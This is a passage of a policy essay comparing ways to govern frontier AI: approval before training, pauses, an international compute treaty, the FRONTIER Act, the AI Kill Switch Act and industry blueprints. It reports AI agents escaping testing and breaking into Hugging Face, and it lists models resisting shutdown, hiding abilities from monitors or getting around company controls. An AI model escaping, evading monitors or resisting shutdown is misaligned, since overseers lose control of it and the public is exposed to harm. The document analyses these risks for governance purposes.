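Supporters also argue that if the state does not control frontier AI, a few companies will. Some of those companies' leaders agree that this is a problem. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI's risks depend heavily on the people who build it and the societies that govern it. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. He also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

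AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks calls this plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic could benefit from rules that kept new competitors out, but the proposed pause would also hold back Anthropic, which has some of the strongest internal models. Whether the plan favours established companies would depend largely on whom it exempted.

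In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) objects to entrusting so much power to the head of a company that is winning the AI race. Without an approval law, people like Amodei and Altman decide which models their companies train and who gets to use them. Anthropic chose its own partners for Mythos Preview, for example. Voters cannot remove these executives, and most outsiders cannot appeal their decisions.

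But companies do not have the same kind of power as a state. They compete with one another and cannot send people to prison. They can also resist the government, as Anthropic did when it refused to support mass surveillance. A company that needed the government's approval for its next training run might find it harder to refuse.

Requiring approval would give the state a veto without taking away the company's power to use an approved model. If officials and the company wanted the same thing, such as a secret surveillance tool, the requirement would not protect anyone. The danger of corporate power is a good argument for outside control, but not for giving the White House or an intelligence agency sole control. An independent regulator answerable to Congress and the courts would be safer.

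### AI projects run by the government

A government could also build frontier models itself, and then there might be no outside body to approve them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would happen if the US government took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), without taking a position on whether it should. The report notes that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act might let the government claim so much computing power that private companies could no longer carry out frontier training runs, though it is disputed whether this would work in practice.

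Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that Congress create a board of technical experts that could approve or reject the training of new models and the expansion of a system's permissions. The board would also set limits on automating AI research. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and those who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case. The project would have its own auditors and a plan for responding to an attempt by insiders to seize power.

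The board would in effect be an approval gate inside the government. It would be better than leaving each decision to the project's managers, who would be under pressure to stay ahead of other countries. But if the president could dismiss its members, it would do little to stop a president from misusing the project. A secret project would have no customers to notice a problem and no company to challenge the government in court. Members of Congress with security clearance could inspect the project and cut off its funding, but they would need to know what to look for.

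If a government has its own AI project, the agency running it should not also review private models. That agency could refuse a competitor's training run, or use what it learns from the application to improve its own model. The NSA already has a milder version of this conflict, because it tests companies' models for abilities that it could use in its own work.

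## Delay, relocation and international competition

Opponents of approval also object that reviews would delay developers, while rivals in countries without them would not have to wait. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, argues that established American developers might cope with a federal licensing scheme, but that their products would fall behind those of countries without such costs. It expects start-ups to fare even worse.

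### How long reviews would hold up a developer

Suppose a developer needs four approvals a year and officials take 30 days to review each one. If all work stops during the reviews, a year's worth of work takes 485 days. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for the extra 120 days would cost $576 million at $2 per chip-hour. If each review took 90 days, the limit in Romney's bill, the same work would take almost two years.

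A review rarely has to stop all of a developer's work. The developer can file its plan for a training run while the cluster is still busy with the previous one. If the review takes 30 days and the developer files 30 days before the cluster is free, it loses no time. If the plan depends on late results and the developer can file only ten days ahead, it waits 20 days. An estimate of the delay can therefore assume that review overlaps with other work at the start of a planned run, but not at a required stop partway through, when training has to wait for the officials' answer.

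Officials cannot finish testing a model until it exists, so a new model may have to wait the full 30 days before the developer can use it internally. Staff keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make research 10% faster, the work they do in those 30 days would have taken about 27 days with it, so the developer loses less than three days.

| What happens during each review | Days lost per review | Days lost over four reviews |
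|---|---|---|
| All work stops | 30 | 120 |
| Training plan filed 30 days before the cluster is free | 0 | 0 |
| Training plan filed 10 days before the cluster is free | 20 | 80 |
| Staff use the old model; the new one would make research 10% faster | 2.7 | 11 |
| Staff use the old model; the new one would make research twice as fast | 15 | 60 |

One new model is unlikely to double the pace of research by itself. But the last two rows show that waiting sacrifices the most progress when a model would greatly speed up research, and those are the models supporters think it is most important to review.

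Start-ups have fewer ways to work around a delay. While Google waits for approval, it can use its chips to answer customers' questions, but a start-up with few customers may pay for chips it isn't using. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for thirty days costs $144 million, more than a third of the $400 million yearly research budget of the start-up in the earlier example. The start-up could wait until it had approval to rent the chips, but the cloud company might no longer have them.

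### Medical and security work

Delay can also harm people outside the company. Suppose a new model leads to a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year. If the drug arrives 30 days later, about 820 people die who would have lived. Years of clinical trials do not reduce that number, because the whole schedule moves back by a month. But the calculation applies only if the work needs the new model, and researchers can use existing models during a review. A law that required approval only for giving a model dangerous permissions, such as starting training runs, would not delay a chemist who used the new model to design molecules.

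A month's delay matters more in computer security. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes a September test of the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). An American developer found that the model could build complete attacks on software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Anthropic's partners therefore had about five months to repair their software before attackers could get a similar tool. A 30-day review before the partners got access would have used up a fifth of that time.

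Officials could shorten the wait for defenders by letting them use a model on isolated machines to find and repair flaws in their own code while the wider review continued. But the ability to find flaws also makes the model dangerous, and OpenAI's tests in July showed that isolation can fail.

### Moving the work abroad

A developer might try to avoid reviews by working in another country. Neither the United States nor the European Union has required approval before training, so there is no record of how developers respond to such a requirement.

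Large computing sites are hard to move. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, puts the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000, or about $3.1 billion for 100,000 chips. A new site would also need enough electricity to run them. Instead of moving a site, a developer could rent or build a cluster abroad, which the US export rule of November 2026 makes fairly easy in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil.

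Internal use is much easier to move abroad than training. A company can quickly copy a model to a foreign data centre, where a few hundred chips may be enough to run its research agents. Staff in California could then use a model running in Brazil.

A law could stop companies from avoiding approval by training abroad if it covered their models wherever the chips are. To escape it, a company would have to move its headquarters and probably many of its researchers, and it would still want chips that are subject to US export controls. The threat of relocation is therefore a better reason to regulate companies instead of sites than to require no approval at all.

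### How far behind Chinese developers are

The more common fear is that American companies would stay and lose to Chinese ones. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. CAISI also found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, had roughly the overall ability of an American model from the previous December. UK AISI, the British testing institute, put the same model four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

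Other comparisons make the gap look smaller. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at programming website interfaces, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the American lead as gone. But a joint British and American evaluation, published by CAISI (2026), found the best American models ahead at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

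The gap may also be widening again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. All these figures compare models that outsiders can use, so they leave out whatever lead American companies have in models they keep in-house.

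If American developers lost 120 days on every year's worth of work while Chinese developers kept up their pace, a four-month American lead would disappear after one year's worth of work and a seven-month lead after less than two. If they lost 11 days instead, the four-month lead would last about 11 years. So the fear of losing the lead is reasonable if reviews stop all work, but not if developers can do most of their work during the reviews.

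Even the first calculation may be too pessimistic, because followers' progress depends partly on the leader's. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, partly through fraudulent accounts. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. If approval required better protection against theft, it could also preserve some of the lead that would otherwise be lost to the review.

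### What China requires

Chinese developers already face a government check before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services for the public in mainland China. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) explains that providers of services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must get a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. One model can need two filings. According to ChinaTalk, Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and once for business customers.

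The measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. The law firm Slaughter and May reads this as an exemption for research and internal applications.

China's separate rules on research ethics apply earlier in development. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, universities and companies that develop AI must set up ethics committees, and applicants must submit their technical plans and data sources before a project can begin. Some high-risk projects then go to a government-led panel of experts.

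| Stage | What China requires |
|---|---|
| Before a project starts | Ethics review, with government-led expert review for some high-risk projects |
| Internal use | Nothing under the 2023 measures |
| Public release | Security assessment and algorithm filing for services that could sway or mobilise the public |

As written, the ethics rules are closer to approval before training than anything in American law. But the examples of high-risk projects that Geopolitechs lists concern public opinion, psychological behaviour and highly automated decisions. The list includes neither computing power nor AI research automation, so the government's experts might never review a very large training run.

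The release check also does not guarantee a safe model. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reports that the rules do not cover changes made after release, and that many Chinese companies lack the computing power for extensive safety training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards, but that was the company's own decision.

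China's example shows that developers can catch up with the frontier while facing a review before release. It is much weaker evidence about requiring approval before training or internal use, because Chinese companies have more freedom at those stages.

### A pause by one country or by several

The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would delay American developers far more than a 30-day review would. Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, argues that China will not stop just because the United States does, so the bill would give Beijing a strategic advantage without removing the risks. He considers many of the worst risks speculative and wants safety research to proceed alongside the development of more capable models.

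Supporters of a slower pace reply that they want China to slow down too. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes this point in a satirical dialogue, where an opponent keeps attacking a one-sided pause that the supporter never proposed. It quotes the campaign group Pause AI and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both call for an agreement among the major powers. The supporter adds that China has more reason than the United States to accept a pause because it is behind, and that people could keep using existing models, but concedes that China might refuse, or sign and then cheat.

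This is a good answer to the general charge that slowing down means surrender, but it is not an adequate defense of the bill. Sanders and Casar would make international agreements and export controls a goal of American policy, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not other countries joined. If the pause lasted about three years, like the one on gain-of-function research that began in 2014, it would be longer than the largest gap that Epoch AI measured.

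Companies face a similar problem among themselves. Each may prefer that everyone slows down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two people acting in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development (Willison, 2026). Some experts favour a deal like those on nuclear arms, with limits on each side and ways to verify them (Fortune, 2026).

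### A worldwide limit on training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can make it safe, which might take decades. They think an American pause alone would provide about six months of extra time.

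The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are very low by the standards of 2026. The 100,000 chips in the worked example would reach the upper limit in about seven hours, and training DeepSeek's R1 model from January 2025 took about four times as many operations as that limit allows.

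To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At 40% efficiency, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to reach 10^22. Someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore complete a run that required approval without getting it, but could hardly complete a banned one. Inspectors at the monitored sites would check whether chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones.

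The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. Without the restriction, monitoring would eventually have to extend to ordinary computers. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted runs used only approved methods. The restriction on research may be the hardest part of the agreement to accept, because it would limit what scientists may study.

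Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including lost benefits, leaks of sensitive information and new powers that governments could abuse. A country could also leave the agreement. Because the chips would still exist, a country with 100,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations within a month. To deal with this, the proposal relies on sanctions and, if they fail, unspecified stronger measures. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will find these drawbacks far too great.

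Governments show little sign of wanting such an agreement. In July, Hajdari found no indication that Beijing wanted to slow down, and China had just founded its own international AI organisation without the United States, Britain or the EU. According to Forkast, all G20 members, including China and the United States, endorsed principles in September that advise against new regulators specifically for AI.

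There is more common ground on testing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Chinese-led body with some foreign contributors, calls for tests of dangerous abilities before deployment and for countries to coordinate how they verify safety commitments. But it is not an official Chinese government position, and it deliberately defines frontier AI without a compute threshold, which the proposed treaty depends on. Scher and colleagues would themselves start with transparency and confidence-building, and limit training only later.

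Their proposal may also have come too late to work through training limits alone. They wanted to stop before anyone built models that could automate AI research, and warned that governments would otherwise also have to control how companies run models. Given what METR found at Anthropic in October 2026, an agreement would now probably have to cover internal use, which is much harder to verify. Even if the chips running 1,000 research agents were in a monitored site and ran only an existing model, inspectors would still have to find out what the agents were working on.

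## Disclosure, audits and stop orders instead of approval

The main alternative to approval lets developers train and use models without first getting permission. They have to report what they are doing, outsiders check the reports, and the government can halt work that looks dangerous. This avoids most of the delay that opponents of approval fear, because reviews hold up work only when something seems wrong. But it relies on officials to notice a danger and act in time.

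### Tiers and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a detailed bill of this kind. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

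The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. It counts a developer's revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
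| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards; have a yearly audit; send officials a summary of risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

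The imaginary start-up with $10 million in revenue would stay in the lowest tier however capable its model was. It would have to report incidents but not the risks of internal use. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so as algorithms improved, increasingly capable models would fall outside the law.

The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, including for internal use. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can calculate whether they do for a model whose chance of escaping is unknown, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

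Verifiers would have much better access than METR had at Anthropic. They could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. At least every six months, they would report to the government and the company at the same time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The company would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to any recommended fixes. The bill does not itself require companies to make these fixes, but it directs a new under secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

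The company chooses its verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to this kind of protection. It thinks nothing could be worse for AI safety than a thriving market of verifiers who are immune from the consequences of their negligence.

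The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The bill doesn't delay the start of the override, but it would give companies at least a year to publish their federal frameworks, so neither set of rules might apply for some months.

### Emergency orders under section 8

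Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. This power covers all three tiers, so it would apply to the start-up too.

The secretary has to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also evade human control, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or help someone develop or release a weapon.

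The procedure has five steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too close, the secretary can skip the warning.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
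4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons.
5. The final order lapses after 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Before then, courts can review a provisional order only if the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose the use of its own model for more than six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. Lutnick's June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. Under this bill, Lutnick would have had to give reasons and send Congress a copy within three days, but Anthropic would still have had no ordinary way to get a court ruling before the order ended.

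The bill also limits informal power by making section 8 the only way federal officials, including the president, can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different reason could argue that this limit did not apply. Lutnick's letter, for example, reportedly cited foreign military intelligence.

An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise, a company automating AI research could hand the work to a slightly altered copy. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, about twice the cost of leaving 100,000 chips idle.

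The bill's reporting duty might have helped more in the Hugging Face case than its emergency power. OpenAI's staff noticed agents on the internet around 26 May. If that counted as a "loss of control", a term the bill does not define, the company would have had to report it by about 29 May, six weeks before the agents found the Hugging Face credentials. Officials would have known about the problem, but they would have struggled to show that a billion-dollar disaster was imminent.

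### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a second bill the same day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The homeland security secretary could order companies to use that ability, and those that refused would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

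According to Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), this power would apply to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because an incident must already have happened. The incident need not be a disaster, and it would be enough for a model to resist shutdown, hide an ability from its monitors or pursue a goal nobody intended.

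The bill does not count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In August, the Office of Rep. Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) cited the hacks by rogue agents as a reason to pass the bill quickly, but those hacks began in structured tests. The government could argue that a test ends when a model leaves its controlled environment, but it would be safer to write that into the law.

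The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Its text appears to exempt a model that a company keeps to itself. The secretary could change this definition by rule, and would have to for the law to cover prototypes like the one OpenAI was testing.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but asking would not suspend the order. If the secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

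### Quarterly reports and 72-hour orders

ARI's blueprint is meant to give officials a good understanding of a company's work before any emergency. It covers developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, which would include the start-up. Government examiners would inspect these companies from the start, much as the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams to supervise the largest banks. Private verifiers could help later, if enough good ones existed, but only the government would judge whether a company's safety framework was adequate.

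The blueprint adapts its rules on AI research automation from the reports that American companies file for investors. A developer would report every three months, and within four business days of discovering a material change. It would state how much of its computing power went to AI working autonomously and what share of the results a person had examined. The developer's own estimates, such as hours of research saved, would only supplement these figures. This is sensible because estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic vary widely.

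Most of this information would stay confidential, and no company would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. This should make companies more candid, although officials could still use a candid report as evidence for a stop order.

ARI's emergency orders would protect companies far better than those in the FRONTIER Act. An order to halt development, internal use or release would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Three days is very little time for officials who do not already know the model. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had twice as long and still could not read all the records themselves. So the orders would work only if the examiners had followed the company closely beforehand.

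ARI's plan is also closer to approval than it looks. If officials and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI suggests halting further development or deployment until they settle the dispute, so the developer would need the officials' agreement to continue.

### Evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would give the government less power. Developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation by CAISI, the federal testing centre, before releasing them publicly. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

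For internal use, the blueprint relies on periodic assessments by outside organisations certified by CAISI. The first priorities for these assessments would include progress towards recursive self-improvement and highly capable internal models. OpenAI admits that policymakers have no reliable way to measure that progress, and wants CAISI to develop one with the companies and other experts. The proposed duty to report incidents covers "deployed models", which might leave out a prototype in testing.

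Two weeks later, the Institute for Security and Technology published a critique by Khan (2026), *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which is a markup of OpenAI's text of the same title. Khan argues that an evaluation without a veto is closer to advice than to a requirement. Publishing the findings puts pressure on a company, and the company may be liable for severe harm afterwards, but neither pressure nor liability can undo a catastrophe. Khan also points out that the deadline rule makes the system weakest when CAISI is busiest. She would prefer a limited extension of the deadline over automatic permission.

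Khan acknowledges that OpenAI's design has an advantage because no single official can stop a company from serving its customers, which protects against the abuses a veto makes possible. But the developer would make the final decision even when the government's own tests had found a serious danger.

Khan's other main worry is that Congress could override state laws before the assessments are ready. The override could take a day, but developing the tests and training the assessors may take years. Khan suggests that government assessors might be quicker to set up than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers.

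### Private verification and resilience

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, wants to start with private verification. In early 2026 he took seriously the possibility of a large jump in the pace of AI progress and of superintelligence within a few years. But in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he opposed setting safety standards at that time because he doubted officials could design good ones and thought they would probably make things worse.

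Ball compared AI companies' safety reports to unaudited financial statements. He proposed that private experts under federal oversight check whether the companies kept their public promises. These experts could also tell the government what automated research meant for security and the economy. This might not require a new law, since an insurer could make verification a condition of covering a developer. Ball disclosed a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

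The weakness of this plan is that a company can comply easily by making modest promises. Ball thought it was too early to decide what companies should promise. That view was easier to defend before the summer's break-ins, which showed that some basic precautions, such as checking a test machine's internet access, are not especially hard to specify.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on what happens outside AI companies. They consider advanced AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what the models can do. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to a writer who favours restricting releases, likewise argues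 that governments can strengthen resilience without such measures.

Resilience could mean repairing software faster, detecting outbreaks earlier or keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack. These measures help whether the dangerous model comes from an American company, a Chinese competitor or someone who stole it, and they are especially valuable against open-weight models, which no regulator can recall. They help much less if a company loses control of its own research. Better hospital backups, for example, would not reveal that a model had designed a flawed successor. Kapoor and colleagues also want better evidence on recursive self-improvement, which mandatory disclosure would help provide.

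### A model that starts its own experiments

A company uses an unreleased model to design experiments, and an engineer starts each one. To save time, the company lets the model start them itself from 6pm on a Friday, and it starts 20 an hour. By 9am on Monday it has started 1,260 experiments that nobody has looked at.

| System | When officials would learn of it | What it would take to stop the experiments | If officials are slow |
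|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for starting runs | Before Friday, from the application | Refusing permission | Engineers keep starting experiments by hand |
| FRONTIER Act | Perhaps in the next quarterly summary | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The experiments continue |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Perhaps never, if the model is only for internal use | An incident that has already happened | The experiments continue |
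| ARI's blueprint | Within four business days, if the change is material | Evidence of present or imminent severe harm | The experiments continue, or an order lapses |
| OpenAI's blueprint | At the next periodic assessment | No power to stop them | The experiments continue |

*The burden of proof* falls on the developer under approval. The developer would have to show that its monitors worked, that the model could use only a limited amount of computation and that somebody was on duty to stop it. If it let the model work alone without applying for approval, an inspector could prove the violation just from the access records. Under a stop-order system, letting the model work alone is legal, and the government has to prove danger from records that the developer holds. That would be hard for experiments on training methods, which would rarely look like an imminent disaster even if they were producing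 a successor that nobody understood. But the developer's burden under approval must not be too heavy, since requiring proof that the model is safe would amount to a ban.

If a model got around its company's controls and did something the company had not permitted, approval would not stop it, because nobody would have applied for it. A stop order would probably come too late. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that discovered the problem on Monday morning would have until Thursday to report it, whereas OpenAI's agents gained administrative access at Hugging Face within hours. Only automatic controls inside the company could act fast enough, although an approval process would let officials test those controls beforehand.

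Slow harm causes a different problem, because an order that required imminent harm might never be available. If the company gradually stopped understanding its own models over a year, ARI's quarterly figures would show the trend and officials would have plenty of time to act, but no single week would look like an emergency.

A slow regulator delays the company under an approval system and leaves the public at risk under a stop-order system. In this case the company's loss is limited, because its engineers can keep working as before. If the regulator's silence counted as approval, the risk would shift back to the public.

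*The cost of errors* depends on how likely and how large the harm is. If the new permission would make research 10% faster, the company loses 2.7 days of progress during a 30-day review. If its 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, that delay costs about $13 million. The table shows how likely an accident must be without a review for the review to be worth its cost, assuming it would prevent half of all serious accidents.

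| Effect of the permission on research | Cost of the review | If an accident costs $1 billion | If an accident costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | $13 million | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Twice as fast | $72 million | 14% | 0.14% |

If a stop order would have prevented half of the same accidents, all these percentages double. The calculation also uses the price of chips as a rough measure of lost research, but that research may be worth far more to the company or to patients waiting for a drug. Disclosure and stop orders are the better choice if the worst that could happen is an unlikely billion-dollar accident. But even a one-in-500 chance of a $100 billion disaster would be enough to justify requiring approval for this step, even if the step doubles the pace of research, unless stop orders would prevent many of the same disasters.

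The case for approval is unusually strong here because letting a model start its own experiments is a single, deliberate decision by the company. The case would be much weaker if engineers only wanted to ask the model questions, since they could check its answers before acting on them. An approval law would still need stop orders for models that get around their controls and for approved uses that turn out to be dangerous.
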